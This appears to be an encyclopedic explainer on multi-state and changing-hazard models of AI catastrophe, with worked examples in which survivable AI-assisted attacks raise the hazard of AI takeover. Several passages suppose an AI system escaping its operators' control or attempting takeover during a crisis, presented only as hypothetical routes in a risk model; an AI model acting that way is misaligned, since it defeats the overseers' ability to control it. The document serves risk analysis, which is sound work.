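# Multi-state and changing-hazard models of AI catastrophe: how one failure can raise the likelihood of others

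## Hazard rates, states and the claim that AI failures feed one another

Multi-state and changing-hazard models are mathematical models in which the chance of a catastrophe depends on what has already happened. Medical statisticians use such models to follow patients from health through illness to death. A few writers have applied them to existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects, including the part that comes from artificial intelligence (AI).

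The models suit sequences like this one. A hostile group uses an AI system to help it attack a country's power grid. People die, but the world survives. The country blames a rival government, relations between the two worsen, and each presses its AI companies to deploy stronger systems before the other does, so the companies cut their safety testing short. Some years later, an AI system escapes its operators' control because of a fault that longer testing would have exposed. The attack made this loss of control more likely in each year that followed, though not inevitable.

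An analyst who combines AI-assisted attack and loss of control as independent risks will miss how an attack can change the chance of losing control. In these models, a *route* is a causal way of reaching catastrophe, such as misuse, war or AI takeover. The attack is a *trigger event*, which is a severe but survivable event that changes the chances of other routes.

### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

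The basic quantity is the *hazard*, or hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard for the tenth year therefore applies only to worlds where the event did not happen in the first nine.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on rules for slowing AI development, gives an example in which the hazard of catastrophe is 0.01 a month for a year. Hazards add up over time, so the *cumulative hazard* is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. A cumulative hazard H gives a survival probability of exp(−H) and a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−H), so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

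The probability of catastrophe within the year is slightly below 12 percent because the risk in later months applies only to worlds that are still intact. In monthly steps, the chance of getting through one month is 0.99 and the chance of getting through all twelve is 0.99^12, or about 0.886, which leaves an 11.4 percent chance of catastrophe. As the steps get shorter, the chance of getting through the year approaches exp(−0.12), or about 0.887.

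Cumulative hazard and probability are nearly equal when both are low, but they diverge as they rise. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed limits on the pace of AI development, in which there is a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI during a rapid takeoff. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386. Doubling the hazard throughout would double this figure to 2.77 but raise the probability only to about 94 percent. Because a cumulative hazard can grow without limit while a probability cannot exceed one, modellers prefer to do their arithmetic on hazards and convert to probabilities at the end.

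### Healthy, sick, dead

A hazard on its own describes one event, so a modeller needs states to describe how one event alters the odds of another. *The Utility of Multistate Models* (Le-Rademacher, Therneau and Ou, 2022), an introduction for medical researchers, defines a state as a subject's status at a given time and a transition as a movement from one state to another. A subject can leave a transient state but not an *absorbing state*, such as death.

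The standard teaching example has three states: healthy, sick and dead. A healthy person may fall ill, or may die without falling ill first. A sick person may die or, in versions that allow it, recover. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients*, a study of fragility fractures, treats illness and death as competing events for a healthy person, since either can happen first, but illness is only an intermediate stage because a sick person can still die.

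Each possible transition has its own hazard. *Bootstrapping complex time‐to‐event data without individual patient data* gives the usual formal definition. The hazard of moving from state *l* to state *m* at time *t*, multiplied by the length of a very short interval, is the probability that a subject in *l* just before the interval is in *m* at the end of it. If healthy people die at a rate of 0.01 a year and sick people at 0.05, then falling ill multiplies the hazard of death by five.

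Removing the sick state and splitting death into several causes gives a *competing-risks* model. It has one living state and several absorbing ones, and the first cause to occur prevents the others. A plain list of existential risks has the same structure. It has no equivalent of the sick state to represent events that weaken the world without ending it.

The forum post *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, whose author has an actuarial background, applies the illness model to existential risk. Its calculation uses only competing risks, but it suggests adding "elevated states", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one, such as a world three degrees warmer in which nuclear war is more likely. A commenter proposed adding an ongoing great-power war and a pandemic. The pandemic might raise biological risks while making some conflicts less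 likely.

In the AI model, the healthy person becomes the *calm state* of the world, the sick person the *elevated state*, and death an irreversible catastrophe. The *terminal hazard* is the hazard of entering an absorbing state from the current state. A *hazard multiplier* is the factor by which a trigger event multiplies another route's hazard, and the *recovery rate* is the rate at which the world returns to the calm state. In the power grid example, the attack moves the world from calm to elevated, and the hazard of losing control of an AI system stays higher until relations mend and testing resumes.

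The data does not carry over to AI catastrophe. Le-Rademacher and colleagues describe a study in which fatty liver disease roughly doubled the risk of death among people with none of three related conditions (diabetes, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats), but made little or no difference among people with all three. The researchers could measure how the effect depended on a patient's existing state because they had observed many deaths. Le-Rademacher and colleagues also warn that a transition made by five or fewer subjects may be impossible to model reliably, and no transition from any state of the world to irreversible catastrophe has been observed.

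The simplest multi-state models also assume that the future depends only on the present state, and perhaps the date, not on anything earlier. Statisticians call this the Markov property, or memorylessness. It is a known flaw in medicine, where patients who have been ill for a long time are more likely to die than those who fell ill last week. According to the forum post, such effects are probably very minor for existential risks. That is an intuition, and the example of the attack gives some reason to doubt it, because a month of hostility might delay a safety test, while ten years of it might dismantle the institutions that run the tests. A modeller can fix much of this by adding states, such as "recently attacked" and "long in crisis", but must then estimate more hazards.

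### The usual way of combining separate risks

Suppose that several routes to catastrophe have probabilities p1, p2 and so on over some period, each judged as if the others did not exist. The usual formula for the chance that at least one of them strikes is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)…

The formula for the total probability of catastrophe multiplies the chances of escaping each route and subtracts the result from one. It follows from adding hazards. If two routes have cumulative hazards H1 and H2, the total is H1 + H2, and the probability of surviving both is exp(−H1 − H2). This equals exp(−H1) times exp(−H2), or (1 − p1)(1 − p2), where p1 and p2 are the probabilities of catastrophe from each route alone.

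The formula can be applied to the estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). For the next hundred years, he put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30, and from a group of other human-made risks at 1 in 50. He gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each, and natural risks far less. These figures add up to 19.0 percent, but the formula gives 17.8 percent, the total in the forum post. Simple addition gives a higher total because it double-counts worlds in which two risks would each have caused a catastrophe. Removing nuclear war from the list lowers the total by about 0.08 percentage points rather than 0.1, because some of the worlds that avoided nuclear war would still have a catastrophe from another cause. The estimates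 are Ord's personal judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces Ord's caption, which says that each could easily be three times higher or lower, and suggests that even this caveat makes them sound too precise.

The formula is exact only if the routes are independent, meaning that nothing that happens on one route, short of final catastrophe, changes the hazard of any other. The total it gives is the *independence benchmark*, which can never exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. If AI failures raise one another's likelihood enough, the true total could exceed even that sum, and refining the separate estimates would not reveal this.

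Analysts often assume that risks are independent because it is convenient, even though they doubt it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) analyses each risk separately but acknowledges that real risks are far more interconnected. In its example, an AI race raises geopolitical tension until an authoritarian regime launches an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

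### Who argues that the harms interact

The idea that AI risks amplify one another is common in the field, and two philosophers have argued for it at length. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, divides the risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing the wrong goals) and systemic risks, but says these categories overlap, since misuse can produce misalignment by corrupting a system's training.

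In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her example is set in 2040, when disinformation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have already weakened society. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash and riots follow. After years of manipulated media, people are too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments turn inward, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

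Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains why a shock might travel further, but an account of irreversible catastrophe must also show that the damage would be permanent, and the reply does not. Kasirzadeh also grants that researchers have yet to build dynamic models of these feedbacks and check them against history and experiments.

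Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar view into three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will interact to make the whole much worse than the sum of the parts, and that the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He supports the second claim by arguing that some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can breed unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, much as COVID-19 at its peaks left British health services with little to spare. Wealthy people can buy protection from the damage, so they have less reason to act on it. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

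Bales's argument comes closest to a hazard multiplier when he applies this to AI takeover. He argues that a takeover attempt that would fail today might succeed during such a crisis. Society may already have handed much of its power to AI systems, so those systems would need less capability to take over. Society would also be worse at noticing the danger and organising a response.

He claims only that all this is plausible enough to deserve study. He sets out to examine how things might go badly wrong, and says he will concentrate on harmful interactions. In a footnote, he acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might instead lead to careful regulation and so reduce other harms. His paper can therefore show how a multiplier above one might arise, but not that the average multiplier is above one.

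Ord contributed the concept of a *risk factor*, which *A critique of The Precipice* explains as something that raises the chance of existential catastrophe without directly threatening one. Security factors lower that chance. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord describes measuring a risk factor by comparing the total existential risk over the century with the total in a world certain to be free of that factor. For example, he guesses that removing war between great powers would reduce the total by about a tenth. The contributions of different factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total risk.

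This definition is clear and puts risks and risk factors on the same scale, but it doesn't explain how a risk factor raises risk. A multi-state model would split the contribution of great-power war into the chance that war breaks out, how long its effects last, and how much higher the other hazards are during that time.

Ord also gives a good reason for caution. In the same interview, he doubts arguments from "double catastrophes", because two independent events with a 1 in 100 chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. A large multiplier also adds little if it acts on a small risk. Ord puts the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at 1 in 10,000. If there were a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change that made such an extinction ten times likelier, the average risk would rise only to 1.45 in 10,000. A stress that was certain to occur and raised his 1 in 10 risk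 for AI by a tenth would add a full percentage point, about two hundred times the increase in the pandemic example. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, adds that stories in which many things go wrong persuade people because they are detailed, although every added detail makes a story less probable. Kasirzadeh's scenario is open to that criticism. The sequence from attack to loss of control is less exposed to Ord's objection, since it acts on the largest risk in his list, but it still needs a trigger that is not too rare.

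These arguments are mainly qualitative. They describe mechanisms and give reasons to take them seriously, but apart from Ord's rough guesses they include no estimates of hazards, durations or multipliers. The models try to make the arguments exact, which requires a number for each step. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step in such a chain needs its own argument or evidence. For example, proof that AI-assisted attacks happen would not show whether governments respond to them by cutting safety tests.

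### Causation, common cause and coincidence

Talk of interacting risks runs together three different things. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, separate two of them when they distinguish domino effects, in which one crisis sets off another, from common stresses that act on several systems at once. (They add feedbacks between systems, which are domino effects that run in both directions.)

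In the causal case, the attack itself raises the hazard of losing control, so that hazard would have stayed lower without the attack. Preventing trigger events therefore avoids their direct damage and also keeps the other hazards lower.

A *common cause* is a shared condition that makes several events more likely without any of them causing another. For example, a commercial race might lead AI companies to neglect both security, which makes attacks more likely, and safety testing, which makes loss of control more likely. In that case, stopping an attack would not reduce the chance of losing control, but slowing the race would. Dependence on the same models and infrastructure could have a similar effect, as Sienicki and Sienicki note.

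A hypothetical example shows how easily a common cause can be mistaken for causation. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a race. If it happens, a severe attack and loss of control each have an independent 20 percent chance; without a race, neither can occur. Each therefore has a 10 percent chance overall. Anyone who sees an attack can infer that the race is on and should double their estimate for loss of control from 10 to 20 percent, even though the attack has caused nothing. It would be a mistake to read that doubling as a hazard multiplier. The common cause also slightly lowers the chance that at least one of the events occurs, to 18 percent from the 19 percent it would be if they were independent overall, because it makes them more likely to occur together. Causation and a common cause can produce the same clusters of events in a historical record, and distinguishing them requires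 statistical tests designed for the purpose.

Coincidence affects how much damage two disasters do, not how likely they are. A blackout during an epidemic may kill more people than the two would at different times, because hospitals need electricity. Expected loss rises while both hazard rates stay the same. Bales's claim about interaction is, strictly, of this kind, because he compares amounts of harm. It becomes a claim about the probability of catastrophe only if the extra damage turns a survivable disaster into an irreversible one, or if, as his argument about weakened capacity implies, it leaves society less able to block some other route to catastrophe.

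## How a two-state model yields more than the sum of its routes

If a survivable AI-assisted attack leaves a society less able to prevent an AI takeover, an early attack does more harm than a late one, because the risk of takeover stays raised for more years. Any formula for the total risk has to reflect this timing effect. Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume that their pathways are independent, but they leave the function that would combine them as a placeholder. A model with two live states is about the simplest way to supply that function.

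### The states, the rates and the equations

The world starts in the calm state. Trigger events occur at a rate of L a year, and the first one moves the world into the elevated state. The terminal hazard, which is the sum of the hazards of all the routes, is h0 in the calm state and h1 in the elevated state. The world returns from elevated to calm at the recovery rate r, so a spell in the elevated state lasts 1/r years on average if no catastrophe cuts it short. All these rates are constant in this model, although real hazards may well grow with time.

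Modellers collect the rates in a matrix, with a row for the state the world is in and a column for the state it moves to:

| From | To calm | To elevated | To catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | −(h0 + L) | L | h0 |
| Elevated | r | −(h1 + r) | h1 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each negative entry is minus the total rate of leaving that state, so every row adds up to zero. The bottom row is all zeros because catastrophe is an absorbing state.

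Let C(t) be the probability that the world is calm at time t, and E(t) the probability that it is elevated. The matrix gives one equation for each:

dC/dt = −(h0 + L) C + r E

dE/dt = L C − (h1 + r) E

The calm state loses probability to catastrophe and trigger events, and gains it from recovery. The elevated state gains probability from trigger events and loses it to catastrophe and recovery. *Analysis of chronic diseases progression using stochastic modeling* (2021) uses the same pair of equations to model fatty liver disease, with an extra exit for patients whose disease advances to a further stage. The world has survived if it is in either the calm or the elevated state, so the probability of survival is S(t) = C(t) + E(t).

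Without recovery (r = 0), the equations can be solved by hand. A world is still calm at time t only if it has met neither a catastrophe nor a trigger event, so

C(t) = exp(−(h0 + L)t).

To be in the elevated state at time t, a world must have stayed calm until some earlier time s, met a trigger event then, and survived the remaining t − s years at the higher hazard. The probability of that history, for a trigger event in a short interval ds, is

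exp(−(h0 + L)s) × L ds × exp(−h1(t − s)).

Adding up these histories over every s from 0 to t gives E(t), and adding C(t) gives the survival formula:

S(t) = exp(−(h0 + L)t) + L/(h0 + L − h1) × [exp(−h1 t) − exp(−(h0 + L)t)]

The formula is standard in medical statistics. Jansen (2026), in *Multilevel network meta-regression for multistate models*, uses it for cancer patients who are stable, progressed or dead, where overall survival is the chance of being either stable or progressed. When h1 equals h0 + L, the bracket and the denominator are both zero, and the formula is replaced by its limit, exp(−h1 t) × (1 + Lt).

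It also has an older counterpart in engineering. In 1961 Freund proposed a model of two components whose lifetimes are independent until one fails, which changes the failure rate of the other. The R documentation for *freund61*, software that fits the model, suggests applying it to the engines of a two-engine plane or to paired organs such as kidneys. Kundu's *A Bivariate Load Sharing Model* derives the probability that a given component is still working at time t in a broader version of the model. With constant failure rates and no simultaneous failures, the result is the survival formula above, where civilisation corresponds to the given component and whatever keeps the terminal hazard low corresponds to the other.

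Kundu doubts that the two lifetimes start out independent. His data come from diabetic patients who had laser treatment in one eye and the traditional treatment in the other, and the same disease affects both eyes. He therefore allows for a shared shock that disables both at once. The two-state model leaves out common causes of this kind, such as a commercial race between AI companies.

### An example over 30 years

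The numbers that follow are invented. There are two routes, misuse and AI takeover. Misuse causes an irreversible catastrophe with a hazard of 0.001 a year, and takeover has a hazard of 0.002 a year in the calm state. Survivable misuse events arrive at 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years, and each would multiply the takeover hazard by seven, to 0.014. The terminal hazards are therefore

h0 = 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003

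h1 = 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015.

The misuse hazard is the same in both states, so the only link between the routes runs from survivable misuse to takeover.

Over 30 years, misuse alone has a cumulative hazard of 0.03, which gives a probability of 3.0 percent, and takeover alone has a cumulative hazard of 0.06, which gives 5.8 percent. "Alone" means that the other route is absent, including its survivable events. The independence benchmark is 1 − exp(−0.09), or 8.6 percent.

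For the linked model, h0 + L is 0.033 and the fraction in front of the bracket is 0.03/0.018, or 1.667. The formula gives

S(30) = exp(−0.99) + 1.667 × [exp(−0.45) − exp(−0.99)]

= 0.372 + 1.667 × (0.638 − 0.372)

= 0.815.

The probability of catastrophe within 30 years is 18.5 percent, more than double the benchmark. At the end of that period, 37 percent of worlds are still calm and 44 percent are elevated but intact. Catastrophes in the calm state contribute about 5.7 points of the total and those in the elevated state about 12.8, even though the average world spends more than twice as long calm as elevated.

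A list of terminal risks would leave out the survivable attacks, which account for most of the total risk in this example. Preventing only the terminal misuse catastrophes would lower the total by 2.5 percentage points, to 16.0 percent. Preventing only the survivable attacks instead would lower it by 9.9 points, about four times as much.

The trigger rate limits how much the link can raise the total probability of catastrophe. Even if every trigger event led to catastrophe at once, the total could not exceed 1 − exp(−(h0 + L)t), which is 63 percent in the example. With trigger events at 0.001 a year instead of 0.03, that ceiling would be 11.3 percent, and any multiplier would add less than three points to the benchmark. Ord's caution about double catastrophes applies here too, because a rare trigger event adds little to the total however much it raises the other hazards.

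### Recovery, uncertainty and events that protect

An elevated state that never ends is a harsh assumption. If it lasts ten years on average, r is 0.1 and some of the probability flows back to the calm state. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* gives the solution for any number of states as a matrix exponential, which a computer can evaluate. With two live states it reduces to

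S(t) = [(k2 − h0) exp(−k1 t) − (k1 − h0) exp(−k2 t)] / (k2 − k1),

where k1 and k2 are the smaller and larger values of

½ × [h0 + L + h1 + r ± √((h0 + L − h1 − r)² + 4Lr)].

In the example, k1 is 0.0056 and k2 is 0.142. The probability of surviving 30 years is 0.862, so the total probability of catastrophe is 13.8 percent. Recovery removes almost half of the excess over the benchmark.

The term with k2 fades within a couple of decades, and from then on the world behaves as if it had a constant hazard of k1, nearly twice the calm hazard of 0.003. With trigger events at 0.03 a year and recovery at 0.1, the world spends about 23 percent of its time in the elevated state. Adding 23 percent of the extra 0.012 to 0.003 gives a rough estimate of 0.0058, close to k1. When recovery is quick compared with the period studied, an analyst can treat the link as a modest permanent addition to the hazard.

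With a constant recovery rate, the world is as likely to recover in the first year after an attack as in the tenth, and the hazard stays at h1 until it does. But the hazard can also change with time, as it did in a study of hip fractures. Llopis-Cardona, Armero and Sanfélix-Gimeno (2021), in *Reflection on modern methods*, followed 34,491 people aged 65 and over who had left hospital in the Valencia region of Spain after breaking a hip. They let the hazard of death after a second hip fracture depend on the time since that fracture, and estimated that it was highest at first and then declined. If the aftermath of an attack were similar, the danger would be concentrated in the first few years, and a recovery effort that took five years to organise would start after much of it had passed.

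The multiplier is unknown, and that uncertainty also affects the total risk. Suppose a trigger event is equally likely to multiply the takeover hazard by 13 or leave it unchanged. The average multiplier is still seven. Without recovery, the total risk is 26.2 percent in the first case and 8.6 percent in the second. These average 17.4 percent, about a percentage point less than the 18.5 percent that comes from using seven throughout. The average is lower because each increase in the multiplier adds less to the total, since the catastrophe can happen only once. A commenter on the forum post made a related criticism of its treatment of Ord's estimates, arguing that a model that ignores uncertainty about the rates will overstate how quickly risk builds up.

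The same formula applies when the trigger event lowers the hazard. Suppose a survivable attack frightens governments into strict controls on AI, which cut the takeover hazard from 0.002 to 0.0005. Then h1 is 0.0015, the fraction in front of the bracket is 0.03/0.0315, and survival over 30 years is 0.928. The total risk is therefore 7.2 percent, below the independence benchmark of 8.6 percent. Kundu describes the engineering equivalent, in which one component's failure frees resources for the other and delays the second failure.

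| Effect of a trigger event on the takeover hazard | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Multiplied by 0.25, no recovery | 7.2% |
| None (independence benchmark) | 8.6% |
| Multiplied by 1.05, no recovery | 8.7% |
| Multiplied by 3, no recovery | 12.2% |
| Multiplied by 7, recovery after ten years on average | 13.8% |
| Multiplied by 7, no recovery | 18.5% |

Whether linked risks are worse than independent ones therefore depends on whether h1 is above or below h0. The evidence for h1's value has to come from outside the model, in practice mostly from expert judgement.

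### Above the benchmark, or above the sum

A total can exceed the independence benchmark without exceeding the sum of the separate routes, because the sum double-counts cases in which both routes would have led to catastrophe and the benchmark does not. For two routes with probabilities p1 and p2, the benchmark is p1 + p2 − p1p2, where p1p2 is the probability of this overlap. In the example, the sum is 8.78 percent, the overlap is 0.17 percentage points and the benchmark is 8.61 percent.

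A total is *superadditive* if it is larger than the sum of the probabilities of the routes taken alone. This is a stronger condition than exceeding the benchmark. If a trigger event raised the takeover hazard by only 5 percent, the total would be 8.70 percent, which is above the benchmark but below the sum. Without recovery, the trigger must multiply the takeover hazard by more than about 1.09 for the total to be superadditive. The gap between the sum and the benchmark is narrow here because the separate risks are small, but it widens quickly as they grow. For example, two routes with a 40 percent chance each have a sum of 80 percent and a benchmark of 64 percent.

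Researchers in other fields draw the same distinction, though their terms vary. In epidemiology, *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* calls the effect of two risk factors super-additive when their joint excess risk is greater than the sum of their separate excess risks, and sub-additive when it is smaller. Pharmacologists use both comparisons. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, describe one test that compares a combination's effect with the sum of the separate effects, and another, called Bliss independence, that compares it with p1 + p2 − p1p2. If each of two drugs has an effect of 25 percent, their combination must exceed 50 percent to count as synergy on the first test but only about 44 percent on the second. A claim that AI risks are "more than additive" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which comparison it uses.

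Foucquier and Guedj also describe how a drug combined with itself can pass both tests for synergy. In their illustration, one drug is split between two tubes that are treated as different drugs. A dose of 4 from either tube has a 25 percent effect. Combining the two makes a dose of 8, and because the response rises steeply between 4 and 8, the effect is 91 percent, enough to pass either test.

Hazards that add avoid this problem. Splitting the takeover hazard of 0.002 into two routes of 0.001 each gives two probabilities of 2.96 percent, which the independence benchmark combines into 5.82 percent, as before. The problem returns if the hazard depends steeply on something the routes share. Suppose that takeover is impossible until the total computing power running AI systems passes some threshold, and that two companies each own slightly more than half of the amount needed. The two companies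 together pose a risk that neither poses alone. The total is superadditive even though no event has changed the hazard, so a superadditive total does not by itself show that one failure makes others more likely.

Trigger events can produce the same extreme result. The disease model in *Bayesian multistate modelling of incomplete chronic disease burden data* (2021) has a zero in its rate matrix where h0 would be, because nobody can die of a disease without first catching it. In the AI example, setting h0 to zero and h1 to 0.012 describes a world in which takeover is possible only after a survivable attack and misuse is never terminal. Each route alone has a probability of zero, so the sum and the benchmark are both zero, but the linked total over 30 years is 10.8 percent.

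### An approximation for small risks

When all the risks are small, the excess over the benchmark has a simple form. A trigger event arrives in a short interval ds around time s with probability of about L ds. The world then spends the remaining t − s years with an extra hazard of h1 − h0, which adds about (h1 − h0)(t − s) to the probability of catastrophe. Multiplying the two and adding up over all s from 0 to t gives

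excess ≈ L × (h1 − h0) × t²/2.

Under the formula, the excess doubles if either the trigger rate or the gap between the two hazards doubles, and quadruples if the period doubles. Links between risks are therefore hard to see over short periods. In the example, they add only about 0.02 percentage points to a benchmark of 0.30 percent over one year. Someone who estimated risks a year at a time, always assuming a calm world, would find the link negligible every time.

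The approximation is fairly accurate over five years, when it gives an excess of 0.45 percentage points and the exact figure is 0.41. Over ten years it gives 1.8 points, compared with an exact 1.5. Over 30 years it gives 0.03 × 0.012 × 450, or 16.2 points, which is nearly two-thirds more than the exact excess of 9.9.

Most of the error arises because the approximation applies the full trigger rate for all 30 years, even though a trigger event has no effect on a world already in the elevated state. It therefore implies that the average world would spend 13.5 years in that state if no catastrophe intervened, when the correct figure is 10.2 years. Correcting this reduces the excess to 12.3 points. Converting cumulative hazard to probability, so that no world is counted as destroyed twice, reduces it to 10.8. Excluding the 8.6 percent of worlds that the calm-state hazard would have destroyed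 anyway reduces it to 9.9.

Recovery makes the approximation even less accurate. If the elevated state lasts ten years on average, the exact excess is 5.2 points, less than a third of the approximation's 16.2. Replacing t²/2 with t/r − (1 − exp(−rt))/r² accounts for the limited length of each spell and gives 7.4 points, which is still too high but usable as a rough upper figure. The exact formula is better for anything beyond a first estimate and takes little more effort.

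### Whether expected losses simply add

A reader who knows finance may object that the total should not exceed the sum, because expected losses add no matter how the risks depend on one another. Bionic Turtle's *Two bonds illustrate linear EL and non-linear UL (StdDev)*, a lesson for students of financial risk, demonstrates this with a portfolio of two bonds. Raising the correlation between them from 0 to 0.4 makes it more likely that both will default and more likely that neither will, but the expected loss stays at $30. By this reasoning, a link between misuse and takeover should only change how often they occur together.

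The objection relies on a correct mathematical rule, that the chance of at least one of two events happening cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, however they depend on each other. If 3.0 and 5.8 percent were the true probabilities of the two routes in the linked world, a combined probability of 18.5 percent would be impossible.

They are not the true probabilities in that world. The cumulative incidence formula in Llopis-Cardona and colleagues gives the chance that a particular route causes the catastrophe. It multiplies that route's hazard at each moment by the chance of having survived so far, and adds up the results. In the linked model this gives 2.8 percent for misuse and 15.7 percent for takeover, which add up to 18.5 percent, as the objection requires. Misuse has fallen slightly from 3.0 percent because takeover now happens first more often. The whole excess comes from takeover,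 whose probability the trigger events raise from 5.8 to 15.7 percent.

Correlation alone could not produce the total of 18.5 percent. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, describes two ways of linking AI failures. In a Markov chain, the current state of the system determines the chance of each next step. With a copula, the analyst chooses a separate probability distribution for each risk and then adds a function that describes how the risks vary together. The copula doesn't change the separate probabilities. If the routes have probabilities of 3.0 and 5.8 percent, the strongest positive dependence would give a total of 5.8 percent, because misuse would occur only where takeover did too. The strongest negative dependence would give 8.8 percent, the most any copula could give. Perrier does allow an analyst to replace one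 of the separate distributions when AI changes it, but any excess over 8.8 percent would then come from that replacement.

Credit-risk modellers face a similar choice. Hatchett and Kühn, in *Credit contagion and credit risk*, describe an older method that imitates correlation by replacing a portfolio of many firms with a smaller number of larger ones. This raises the variance of defaults but keeps the average number the same. In their own model, one firm's default usually raises the default probability of its trading partners, but can lower it if the firms are competitors.

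One event can make another more likely without raising the chance that at least one of them happens. *An extension of Davis and Lo's contagion model* (Rullière, Dorobantu and Cousin, 2009) sets out and generalises a model in which each bond can default directly or through infection by another that has defaulted. If two bonds each have a 10 percent chance of defaulting directly and, once in default, a 50 percent chance of infecting the other, infection raises each bond's probability of default from 10 to 14.5 percent and the expected number of defaults from 0.20 to 0.29. The chance of at least one default stays at 19 percent, because infection needs a first default to start it.

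The two-state model is not subject to this limit because its trigger events are survivable and so do not count towards the total. If only irreversible catastrophes could raise the hazards of other routes, the increase would come too late to change the chance of at least one such catastrophe.

Adding a link between failures can count some of them twice. Hatchett and Kühn accept that their own work could fairly be criticised for this, because they take each firm's basic default probability from historical data and then add contagion, although contagion may have caused some of those past defaults. They reply that contagion changes the average outcome very little in their simulations and matters mainly in times of economic stress. That reply does not work for the AI example, where the link doubles the total.

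Anyone who puts numbers into a two-state model therefore has to check what an estimate of takeover risk already includes. A forecaster who says 15.7 percent after considering every way the next 30 years might go, including attacks, has already counted the effect of attacks on takeover risk. Treating that figure as the risk in a calm world and then multiplying the hazard by seven after an attack would count the effect twice. Ord's estimates raise this problem because his way of measuring risk factors implies that his totals already include the effects of factors such as great-power war. His 1 in 10 for AI is better read as a total to divide between calm and elevated states than as a calm-state risk to multiply.

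A government cannot decide which catastrophes to prevent from the totals alone, even if they are correct. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert all of them, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost when considered on its own. A link between the hazards complicates the choice further. In the example, stopping survivable attacks lowers the total by 9.9 points, but it would not lower the total at all if takeover were already impossible, because those attacks affect the total only through takeover.

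## Hazards that change with time, and events that set off further events

In the two-state model, an early attack does more harm than a late one because the world spends more years in danger. That result depends on constant rates. If AI systems grow more capable every year and the effects of an attack wear off, a late attack can do far more harm than an early one. The model's rates are also the same in the first month of a crisis as in its tenth year. Because the model has only one elevated state, a second attack during a crisis has no effect in the model.

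Medical statisticians have notation for the first two of these gaps. In *Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics*, Xu and Mansmann (2026) write the rate of moving from state i to state j as λij(s, t), where t is the present time and s is the time at which the patient entered state i. The rate can be constant, or it can depend on t, on the time since entry (t − s), or on both. Modelling the cumulative effect of repeated attacks requires a different kind of model, one that uses the dates of all past events.

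### Hazards that depend on the date

The main reason to let hazards change with the date is that AI capability keeps rising. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report evidence of this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from tests of public models by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Better safeguards could offset the effect of rising capability on hazard, but a model that holds the hazard of AI takeover fixed for 30 years assumes that they will offset it exactly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes hazard depend on capability and assumes that three quarters of the danger in an 18-month takeoff falls in the last three months.

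When the hazard changes with time, the probability of catastrophe is still 1 − exp(−H), but the cumulative hazard H is now the area under the hazard curve. The two-state equations also keep their form, with functions of time in place of the constants, but a single matrix exponential no longer solves them. A common workaround is to hold the rates constant within short intervals, as Jackson (2025) describes for medical models in *Stable and practical semi-Markov modelling of intermittently-observed data*. The modeller then solves each interval separately and multiplies the results together.

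For an example with invented numbers, let the takeover hazard be 0.001 × 2^(t/5) a year, where t is the number of years from now. It starts at 0.001, doubles every five years and reaches 0.064 in year 30. Over the 30 years the cumulative hazard is 0.454, which gives a 36.5 percent chance of takeover. Now add one survivable attack at time T, which triples the takeover hazard for five years and then has no further effect. Tripling adds twice the hazard that would have built up anyway, so the attack adds

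2 × ∫ 0.001 × 2^(t/5) dt, from T to T + 5, = 0.0144 × 2^(T/5).

| Year of the attack | Added cumulative hazard | Chance of takeover within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 36.5% |
| 5 | 0.029 | 38.3% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 40.1% |
| 15 | 0.115 | 43.4% |
| 20 | 0.231 | 49.6% |
| 25 | 0.462 | 60.0% |

An attack in year 20 adds eight times as much hazard as the same attack in year 5. A constant-rate model would miss this difference. Spreading the same total hazard of 0.454 evenly over 30 years gives about 0.015 a year, and an attack that triples this rate for five years adds 0.15 whenever it comes. That is about five times the correct amount for an attack in year 5 and a third too little for one in year 20.

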